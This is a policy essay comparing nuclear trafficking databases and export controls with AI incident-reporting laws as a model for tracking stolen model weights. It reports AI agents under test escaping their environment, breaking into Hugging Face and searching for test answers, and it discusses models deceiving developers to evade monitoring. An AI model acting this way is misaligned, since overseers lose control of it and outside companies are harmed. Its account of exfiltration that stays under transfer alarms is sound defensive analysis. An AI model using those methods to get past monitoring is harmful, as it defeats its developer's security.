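# Tracking stolen AI model weights: lessons from nuclear trafficking databases and export controls

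## What model weights are and why nuclear registries might help to track them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the company that trained it. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing the most capable models and keep the weights of most of them secret. If someone copies those weights without permission, other companies and governments have reason to want to know, but there is no international register of such losses.

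States that lose nuclear or radioactive material can report the loss to a database shared by many governments, and can ask one another for help. States that control the export of sensitive goods warn one another about buyers they have turned away. Both kinds of arrangement have run for decades, but it is an open question how much of them would carry over to a stolen AI model. The obvious difficulty is that a thief can copy a model file while the owner keeps the original.

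### What the numbers do

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. Much of this arithmetic is weighted sums. For instance, with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = −2, which goes on to the next layer. The final output is a score for every token that could come next.

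The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model a very large amount of text, measures how far each prediction was from the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), an influential report by the American research organisation RAND, uses "weights" to mean all of a model's learnable parameters, including the constants it adds to each sum.

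The file is therefore a very long list of numbers, and useless by itself. According to RAND, a holder also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of which numbers to multiply and in what order. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small and many engineers have to know it, and suggested that a holder might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens in 2024, so $100 would have bought at least 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words. By comparison, it quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

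### Why a thief would want them

Training a leading model takes data, specialised chips, money and a stock of technical tricks, and the weights are the result. They attract thieves mostly because anyone who copies them can skip the training. RAND's team, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, concentrated on weights for this reason and because a company can realistically guard them. Few uses of a model require anyone to read the whole file, so a company can keep the copies in a small number of places and let most people reach the model only through a restricted interface.

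A later RAND study makes the same point from the other side. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, looked at the know-how behind AI systems and found it much harder to contain than weights, since it sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. For a registry this matters a good deal. An official can enter a discrete file in an inventory, with an owner, a size and a date. Nobody can do that for an idea that an engineer mentioned over dinner. (The two are not wholly separate, as the study concedes: weights can reveal some of the techniques that went into them.)

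Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, describes possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. RAND judged at the time that no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable of these attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. Its report left planning for the aftermath of a theft outside its scope. If prevention will sometimes fail, someone has to do that planning, and the nuclear and export-control precedents could help.

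### Running a model without its safeguards

Some of a developer's safeguards against misuse run on its own servers, where filters screen requests and answers, staff and software watch for suspicious accounts, and the developer can cut off a user. None of these come with the weights file. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that many limits on content and use are in the weights themselves or in closely connected layers.

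Safeguards of that second kind remain in a stolen copy, but they give limited protection because the holder can train the model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, notes that users can undo a model's safety training in this way. Its evidence comes from models whose weights are public, but I see no reason it should be harder with a stolen one.

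Researchers are trying to develop weights that resist tampering, but have not yet achieved robust results. When a developer fixes a fault in a model on its own servers, the fix reaches every user at once, but copies elsewhere remain unchanged.

### Leaked weights, open-weight models and distillation

Leaked weights are weights obtained by anyone the developer did not authorise, whether through hacking, an insider or a mistake. An open-weight model is one whose developer has deliberately published the weights for download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. The files look alike on a disk and can be used in the same ways. But the publisher of an open-weight model chooses when to release it, can test it beforehand, and knows that everyone may have it. After a leak, the only holder may be one unidentified person, and the developer may not know that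 anyone has the weights. There is something to track only after a leak. As RAND observed, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

Open-weight models also put a rough time limit on the damage from a leak. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A leading model stolen today may therefore have abilities that anyone can download next year. By comparison, caesium-137, a radioactive material common in industry, takes about thirty years to lose half its activity. The short gap between models is a reason to report thefts quickly and not to spend much effort on one discovered three years late. This is only a rule of thumb, because benchmarks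 measure general ability and the publishers of open-weight models may filter out the knowledge that makes a particular stolen model dangerous.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Developers often do it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), accused six companies of distilling American models against the terms of use: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024.

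Some details of the accusation are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it drew on, and those came out in August and September 2025. Even if every detail were right, a register of stolen weights would be the wrong tool, because no file has left the original developer's servers and the new model has its own weights, perhaps a different number of them.

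### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although weights have leaked. In 2024, RAND already knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. RAND was referring to Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023 after Meta had given it to selected researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights seem to have leaked through people who had received them with permission, rather than through a break-in at the developer.

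The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. In November 2026 it acknowledged that intruders had affected "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes them as unfinished model weights. The old finding is therefore out of date for the industry as a whole, but it probably still holds for the finished models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable systems. None of them appears to have publicly confirmed such a loss.

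The short list of publicly known thefts is equally consistent with good security and with thefts that nobody has noticed or admitted. A theft enters the public record only if the developer notices it, establishes what happened and discloses it, and a developer with customers and investors has reasons not to disclose it.

### Two families of regime

Governments have built international systems to deal with missing nuclear and radiological material and with accidents that cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run its Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) since 1995, a few years after smuggled uranium and plutonium began to turn up in Europe following the collapse of the Soviet Union. States voluntarily report lost, stolen, smuggled or found material to it. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, also commits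 its members to cooperate in recovering stolen nuclear material. Two further conventions, which states adopted within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, cover early warning of nuclear accidents and assistance in nuclear or radiological emergencies. Together, these systems alert people who have never seen the material that it is missing, and let countries without the right experts get help from abroad.

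Export-control regimes deal with ordinary trade, where the owner of the goods wants to sell them. A government may refuse a licence for a machine tool because it suspects the buyer of building missiles, but the refusal achieves little if the buyer then gets the same tool from a neighbouring country. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, or of the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, therefore send one another denial notices when they refuse a particular export. The aim is to stop a transfer before it happens. These notices are relevant to leaked weights mainly because, as RAND observes, a thief who already has the file still needs chips to run it on, and somebody has to supply those chips or rent them out.

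### An invented case

The following invented theft illustrates each step, from the first report to the attempt to limit the damage.

Suppose a frontier developer has a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte (10¹² bytes), or 8 × 10¹² bits. If an intruder copies it over a line that carries 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second, the transfer takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Afterwards, the developer's own file is still in place and unchanged, and the model keeps running for customers.

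One byte per weight is a convenient assumption. Developers often use two, which would double both the size and the time, and a holder who accepts some loss of quality can store a weight in half a byte. The scale remains the same in either case. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and a watchful company could notice a terabyte leaving a building at night, although that much data also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

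A stolen radioactive source leaves an empty place in a storeroom, can be in only one country at a time, and gives off radiation that a border detector may pick up. If the police find it, the incident is over. The invented developer, by contrast, has nothing missing to report. The intruder may have passed on ten copies of the weights within hours, and recovering one would not recover the other nine. Which procedures for lost sources and suspicious buyers would still work for a stolen file?

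## Deciding which events must be reported

Any register needs a rule for which events to include. States took years to agree on a very broad rule for nuclear and radioactive material. The three current US AI laws have much narrower rules. Under all three, a developer could have its best model stolen and have no duty to report the theft.

### How the database outgrew smuggling

The IAEA set up the ITDB, called the Illicit Trafficking Database until 2012, to collect cases of smuggling. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023), a handbook for the officials who send and receive the reports, describes how the scope widened after a meeting of these officials in November 2000 recommended adding other unauthorised activities. States can now report anyone who acquires, supplies, possesses, uses, transfers or disposes of material without authority, deliberately or by accident,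 whether or not it crosses a border. They can also report attempts that failed or were stopped, material that has gone missing, and uncontrolled material that turns up. All these events involve material "out of regulatory control", a phrase that became part of the database's official subtitle in 2012.

The IAEA also encourages states to report scams, such as an offer to sell harmless metal as uranium. A fake offer can still expose a willing buyer, and other states may recognise the seller next time.

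An incident can qualify without anyone being hurt. If a hospital cannot find a radioactive source, its government has an incident to report, even if the source is still somewhere in the building. Reporting is voluntary, including for states that have joined, which probably made a broad scope easier to accept.

### Sorting by motive after the report

A scope this wide mixes thefts with clerical errors. In 2006 the IAEA's staff therefore began to sort incidents into three groups, but the early version did not show which ones had a link to trafficking, because the IAEA had trouble finding a suitable definition of the word. It had one by 2015, and in July of that year the states' officials agreed on the present groups. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, a page on the agency's data portal, defines them as follows:

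- **Group I:** the state's report contains enough information to establish a link to trafficking or malicious use, or at least to make one likely. Scams belong here.
- **Group II:** the report contains too little information to decide either way.
- **Group III:** the report contains enough information to show that the incident is not connected with trafficking or malicious use, or is unlikely to be.

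Suppose someone steals a builder's van carrying a density gauge that contains caesium-137. The thief may have wanted the van, the scrap metal or the caesium. If the database accepted only trafficking cases, the government would have to establish the motive before it could report the theft, and customs officers in neighbouring countries might not hear about the gauge for weeks. Under the present rule, the government can report the theft at once, and the incident goes into Group II. If the police then find the van stripped for parts and the gauge in a ditch, the incident fits Group III better.

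An event is reported before anyone has to decide what happened. An owner usually knows whether material is missing but may never learn why. Between 2000 and 2015, the database ran with its broad scope and no agreed definition of trafficking, which would hardly have been possible if each report had depended on one.

One drawback is that Group II can fill up with cases that nobody resolves. Another is that a case's group depends on what the state itself reports, so a government that would rather not admit to a smuggling problem can send a vague report.

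Radioactive material can be out of *regulatory* control because a regulator licensed somebody to hold it. Nobody licenses the possession of model weights, so this part of the rule has no direct equivalent for AI. The nearest substitute is the developer's permission, so the register would cover weights held by anyone the developer did not authorise. A "find" would then be a file that looks like a secret model, discovered on a sharing site or a seized computer, perhaps before its developer has noticed a leak.

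### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers must report "critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
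- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage to property, from certain acts of a model;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

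If the developer in the invented case discovers the theft the next morning, it has nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody has been injured. It would have to report the theft only if it later learned that the theft had led to an injury. That injury could happen eight months later in another country, with the stolen copy running on a computer the developer cannot see, and someone would have to trace the injury back to that copy.

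SB 53's emergency rule does not close this gap. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, but only if the risk comes from a critical safety incident. A theft does not count as one until it has injured somebody.

Could the theft of a very valuable model count as a billion-dollar loss of property? It seems not. The definition covers damage from something the model does, such as an autonomous cyberattack, and not the loss a company suffers when a burglar takes the model. (A model that copied itself out might be a different matter, since evading its developer's control is on the list.)

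New York nearly adopted a better rule. Under the bill the legislature first passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a developer had to report theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no actual injury had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had proposed giving developers 15 days to report, and only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators negotiated a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report on reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

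The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the state's earlier wording with California's definition, so a theft of model weights no longer counts unless it causes death or injury. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report incidents faster in New York than in California, and on weaker evidence.

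Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same definition and a similar 72-hour rule. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start a year later.

Reasonable belief is a sensible standard for reporting weight theft, because a developer will often have signs of copying but no proof. It is of limited use here because the developer would have to believe both that somebody copied the weights and that somebody got hurt as a result.

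### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by a list of harms, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

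The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) gives more detail. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines come from the code, since the Act sets no number of days for general-purpose models, although a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, attributes them to the Act.

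The code gives the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious breach, whether an intruder or the model itself copies them. A signatory would therefore have to report the hypothetical theft within five days, even though nobody was hurt. A provider that has not signed could cite the Act's list of harms to argue that it has no such duty. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, so that argument may be tested.

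| Rule | Trigger relevant to stolen weights | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Date; why the event qualifies; short plain statement; whether it involved internal use of the model |
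| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | New office in the Department of Financial Services; same authorities for the 24-hour notice | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; same authorities for the 24-hour notice | Date; why the event qualifies; short plain statement; the state's reporting form also covers internal use |
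| EU AI Act | Serious incident, defined by harm | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice (signatories) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days from becoming aware | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved and response, with an analysis of causes to follow |

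A developer could meet the American reporting requirements in one paragraph, without stating how much of the model the thief copied or where the copies might be.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions, though it was not a theft of weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets for download, had told law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment. The agents had escaped and searched for the answers to the test.

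This was plainly the sort of event that a government would want to know about. Yet Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it. Nobody suffered physical injury, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars, so that of the four kinds of critical safety incident only deception could apply. Every element of that definition has to hold at once:

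- *Deception of the developer.* The agents bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers, which may qualify. But perhaps they simply used every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide it.
- *Outside a test designed to bring the behaviour out.* This is arguably true, because OpenAI was testing for hacking on set tasks and, as far as anyone knows, did not plan for an attack on a real company.
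- *A materially higher catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this the hardest to show. Better hacking raises the possible damage from a model, but so do most other improvements.

They conclude that the answer is unclear. The result is the same for all three state laws they consider, because the laws share a definition, although only California's was in force at the time.

Their main objection, which applies beyond this case, is that a company may not be able to tell whether its model practised deception, or whether the event points to a higher risk, until somebody has investigated. Reports are supposed to supply that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it. The ITDB avoids this problem by accepting incidents before anyone has established a link to trafficking.

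Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures. They give theft only one sentence, but it is easier to define than loss of control because whether somebody copied a file is a question of fact, though it can be hard to answer. Deciding whether a model deceived its makers depends partly on what "deceived" means.

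### Wide and narrow triggers

Several members of Congress have proposed a wider trigger. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about unauthorised access to weights, theft of weights, or an attempted theft that had "a credible prospect" of success. A developer would have to report if it reasonably believed that one of these events had happened, even if no harm resulted. The report would include the date of discovery, any suspected culprit, the method of attack and the implications for national security, as far as the developer knows them. The bill also covers near misses that the developer escaped by luck. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 25 June, before the Hugging Face break-in became public.

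The FRONTIER Act, a broader bipartisan bill, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it as making unauthorised access to weights reportable even if it causes no harm. Also on 23 July, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a third bill that is mainly about powers to shut models down but would also require incident reports.

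An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), instead bases the definition on a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that a frontier system poses no unacceptable threat. The company would write this case before releasing the system. Any event that weakens a claim in it would be an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a company that had claimed its model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid would have to report finding an amateur using the model to do this.

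Ortega defends including near misses by pointing to other dangerous industries. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories that work under the genetic-engineering rules of the National Institutes of Health must report any organism that escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. An escaped organism is arguably a better comparison for leaked weights than a caesium source, since it can multiply and the laboratory still has its own stock.

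Ortega's scheme covers publicly deployed systems and was not designed for stolen weights, but it could still catch some thefts. If a company's case relies on filters that run on its own servers, a stolen copy without those filters undermines it. However, a company that made fewer claims would have fewer incidents, as Ortega admits, and an agency would need to check its document beforehand. An unreleased model, perhaps the most attractive target, would have no such document under the current scheme.

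There is a reasonable case for keeping triggers narrow. Reports take time, and they fall due when a security team is busiest. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a vague trigger could lead cautious lawyers to report everything. A report also describes a weakness that may not yet be fixed, and each additional reader could leak it. Ortega favours near-miss reporting but still wants clear criteria so that officials do not lose time to false positives.

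Requiring developers to report every suspicious attempt to reach their weights could create a lot of work over trivial cases. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each record 300 such attempts in a year, and an official needs two working days for each report. The 3,000 reports would take 6,000 days, or about 27 people working 220 days a year. If developers reported only the one attempt in fifty that had a credible chance of success, there would be 60 reports and 120 days of work. This suggests that the burden would come mostly from reports of attempts. Confirmed thefts of frontier weights are so rare in the public record that requiring a report of each one would hardly burden anybody.

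To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the wider the range of events a company must report, the less its first report should have to include. More demanding disclosures can be reserved for a narrower range of events. If a quick report would interfere with stopping the attack, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. They also want firm rules on confidentiality. The nuclear system makes a similar separation by keeping the ITDB independent of the channels states use to send urgent warnings about accidents, so a minor loss can be recorded without setting off an emergency response. SB 53, by contrast, uses one definition of an incident for both ordinary and urgent reports.

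If a duty to report begins only when a company knows or believes something, the company can avoid the duty by not looking. Arnold and Llerena point out that if the findings of a risk assessment trigger reports and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company has a reason to do a poor one. It would likewise have a reason to keep poor records of who opened the weights file. A wide trigger would therefore work properly only with some minimum standard of monitoring.

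### Six events under two rules

The table below applies the ITDB's logic and SB 53 to six things that might happen to the invented model. In it, "out of the developer's authorised control" replaces the ITDB's "out of regulatory control", and nobody has been harmed so far in any of the six cases.

| Event | Under the ITDB's logic | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies all one trillion weights | Report, Group I | No duty to report |
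| The connection fails after 400 billion weights | Report, Group I | No duty to report |
| A thief takes a version fine-tuned for chemistry | Report, Group I | No duty to report |
| An intruder could read the file for six hours, but no record shows whether he copied it | Report, Group II | No duty to report |
| A stranger offers the weights for sale but has only random numbers | Report, Group I (scam) | Outside the definition |
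| A rival trains a new model on the original's answers (distillation) | Outside the scope | Outside the definition |

The full theft goes into Group I because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for copying a terabyte of secret weights. A stolen laptop that happened to contain the file would start in Group II, because it is more like the builder's van.

In the *partial copy* case, the thief gets 400 gigabytes in 320 seconds and probably cannot run the model. Under the ITDB's logic, this is both an unauthorised acquisition and a failed attempt to take the rest, and states can report either. SB 53 defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so the 400 billion stolen presumably count, but a fragment that does not run is unlikely to cause the death or injury that would make the theft reportable. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights as whatever is sufficient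 to reproduce or operate the model, so a fragment might not qualify, although the attempt to take the whole file would still be reportable.

A *fine-tuned version* has the same status as the original model, because SB 53 adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that used for the original training. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the fine-tuning 10²³, the total is 3.001 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold. Deciding who must report is harder, for example if the thief took the copy from a company that was only hosting it, as could have happened at Fireworks AI. SB 53 puts the duty on frontier developers, which excludes a host that has never trained a frontier model, so the developer would depend on the host to tell it about the theft. Under the ITDB, a state can report a loss no matter who suffered it.

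Under the ITDB's grouping, a report of a *false offer* need not wait for the developer to test the seller's sample, which may take days, because a real sale and a fraud both belong in Group I. SB 53 has nothing comparable. Members of the public can report only critical safety incidents under the act, and a fraud does not qualify because it involves no access to any weights.

Distillation falls outside both because it doesn't involve taking a file. Similarly, the ITDB has no category for someone who learns to make an equivalent material. Governments have other tools against distillation.

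The *unexplained access* fits the nuclear scheme least well. After a break-in at a store of radioactive sources, an inspector can count them to see if any are missing. If one is, the remaining question is why someone took it, and Group II covers cases where the motive is uncertain. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so investigators at an AI company may not know whether an intruder took anything. A register of leaked weights would need a second label beside the motive, to show whether copying is confirmed, suspected or ruled out. New evidence could then change one label without the other. How many entries moved beyond "suspected" would depend on what the developers' systems had recorded during the access.

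## Noticing that weights have been taken

A developer can only report a theft that it has noticed. Nuclear plants look for missing material mainly by measuring their stock and comparing it with their records, a procedure called nuclear material accountancy. This method has a serious weakness even for plutonium, and it hardly works for model weights.

### How a nuclear plant takes stock

A plant that processes plutonium divides itself into areas and closes the books for each area at regular intervals. Staff start with the amount they measured last time, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what they measure now:

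opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. According to its records, it should now hold 520 kg. If staff measure 515 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

This doesn't mean that somebody stole 5 kg. Some of it may have stuck to the inside of pipes, a clerk may have entered a shipment wrongly, and no instrument is exact. The figure can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. These problems arise with powders and liquids. Staff can count sealed fuel rods, so a shortfall there means that a rod is missing.

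To judge how much a discrepancy matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). At 90% enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235.

A large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1% has an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so its operators cannot rule out a loss of that size. If 80 kg is the standard deviation, measurement error alone will produce an apparent loss of more than 80 kg about one year in six. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, the operators would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 132 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 263 kg.

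Better instruments and more frequent stocktaking reduce the problem. The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which let inspectors see, without weighing the contents, that somebody has opened a container. It designed these checks to catch governments diverting material to weapons and leaves protection against thieves to each state, but the arithmetic is the same whether a government or a thief takes the material.

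### Seizures that began without a reported loss

The best-known theft of this kind took place in 1992 at Luch, a nuclear research organisation near Moscow. An employee, Leonid Smirnov, took home about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, in many portions over several months. Each portion was small enough to pass as a normal processing loss, so the accounts showed nothing unusual. Police caught him by chance while dealing with stolen batteries. The uranium he took contained about 1.35 kg of uranium-235, a twentieth of a significant quantity.

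*Nuclear and Radiological Security in a Global Context* (Jones, 2010) lists 21 seizures of highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1992 and 2003, starting with Luch, based on figures from American government auditors and the IAEA. Police investigations alone account for 17 of them. The other four are credited to customs officers in Bulgaria, border police in Georgia, a forensic test in Germany, and a combination of police work and border detectors in Georgia.

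Four seizures on the list involved uranium of almost exactly the same enrichment. In the largest, in December 1994, Czech police seized 2.7 kg enriched to 87.7%. There were three smaller seizures, one in Germany in June 1994 and two in the Czech Republic in June 1995. This suggests that all four came from one stock, which had been losing material for at least a year. No owner has publicly admitted the loss.

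Not every case fits this pattern. When thieves took naval fuel from the Sevmorput shipyard near Murmansk in November 1993, they left a door open and guards noticed. Jones explains how each seizure came about but not whether the owner already knew of the loss, and a police investigation can start with a report from the owner. The list therefore supports only the conclusion that outsiders found a good deal of weapons-usable material, in at least some cases before the owner noticed it was missing.

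All these amounts were small. The largest seizure of uranium-235, in Russia in March 1994, was about 2.7 kg, or 11% of a significant quantity. The largest seizure of plutonium was 0.4 kg, or 5%. Losses of this size would fall within the measurement error of a big plant. The American auditors thought some of the seized amounts might have been samples to attract a buyer, in which case the seller may have had more.

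A registry that relied on owners to report thefts would have had no entry for the Luch theft until the police made an arrest. The ITDB avoids this problem by also recording material that has been found. A registry of leaked weights would need reports from police, hosting companies and security researchers even more than a nuclear one does, because a developer still has its weights after someone copies them and so cannot discover the theft by checking its inventory.

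### Why counting fails for a file

The invented developer has one authorised copy of its model, a file of one terabyte. An intruder copies it overnight. In the morning the developer takes stock in the nuclear way:

1 terabyte + 0 − 0 − 1 terabyte = 0

A stocktake of model weights would find nothing missing even if an intruder had made ten copies, because copying leaves the original in place. A computer can count every byte without measurement error. The developer can also confirm that the original is intact by computing a hash, a short code that changes with almost any change to the file. But these checks only establish that the developer still has its model. They would catch a thief who deleted or altered the original, which few thieves have a reason to do.

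A developer could instead balance the *flow* of data by comparing what left its machines with what it can explain. If those machines send out 100 terabytes a day and staff can explain all but 1% of that, one terabyte remains unexplained. That is the size of one copy of the model, so the developer has the same problem as the plutonium plant.

A developer can make stolen weights easier to notice by letting the machines that hold them send out nothing but written answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as 250 million such answers and should stand out. A stolen copy is much harder to spot on a machine that also sends out backups, training data and video.

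### Four ways to notice a copy

Since stocktaking doesn't work, a developer has to rely on other evidence, mainly lists of authorised copies, records of access, alarms on large transfers, and searches for copies outside the company.

A *list of authorised copies* records where each copy is, who is responsible for it and when it should be deleted. If staff find the weights on a machine that is not on the list, they know something is wrong. After a break-in, the list also shows investigators which machines to examine first. The American government briefly collected some of this information. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

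A developer's list of its weight copies cannot include the thief's copy, and scanning the developer's machines will not find one stored elsewhere. The list also goes out of date whenever an engineer makes a backup and forgets to enter it. For copies at outside hosts, the developer has to trust the host to keep its own list.

*Access records* show which account opened the file, when, and from which machine. They are useful for investigating afterwards. When an intruder used stolen keys to the cloud account of TinaCloud (2024), a service for editing websites, the company used its logs to confirm which systems the intruder had reached. But an intruder with an employee's password looks like that employee in the records, and a dishonest employee can use their own account. Somebody with full control of a system may also be able to switch off or delete its logs. Even in a complete log, the entry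 for a theft may look like the entry for a restart, because a server has to read the whole file each time it loads the model.

*Alarms on large transfers* are the only one of the four that could stop a theft in progress, but they can miss a thief who moves the data slowly. One terabyte spread over 30 days comes to about 33 gigabytes a day, or 3 megabits per second, which is less than a high-definition video stream usually needs. This is Smirnov's method of repeatedly taking amounts too small to stand out, applied to data. A thief who first compressed each weight to half a byte would need to move only 500 gigabytes. The alarms will also miss data that is carried out on a disk, or moved between two accounts at the same cloud provider along an unmonitored route.

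*Searches outside the company* look for the file on sharing sites, criminal markets and seized computers. They work when the thief publishes or sells the weights. The design-software company Autodesk, for example, says that in August 2026 security researchers found data on the dark web that came from an attack. A government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep them off such sites, and the search would find nothing. If a search finds a file, the developer still has to establish that it is the stolen model, which somebody may have altered.

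These four methods have different gaps, so a developer would want all of them. I worry least about the careless outsider, whom any one of them might catch. The hardest thief to catch is an insider who copies the weights slowly and never publishes them.

### The Fireworks AI breach

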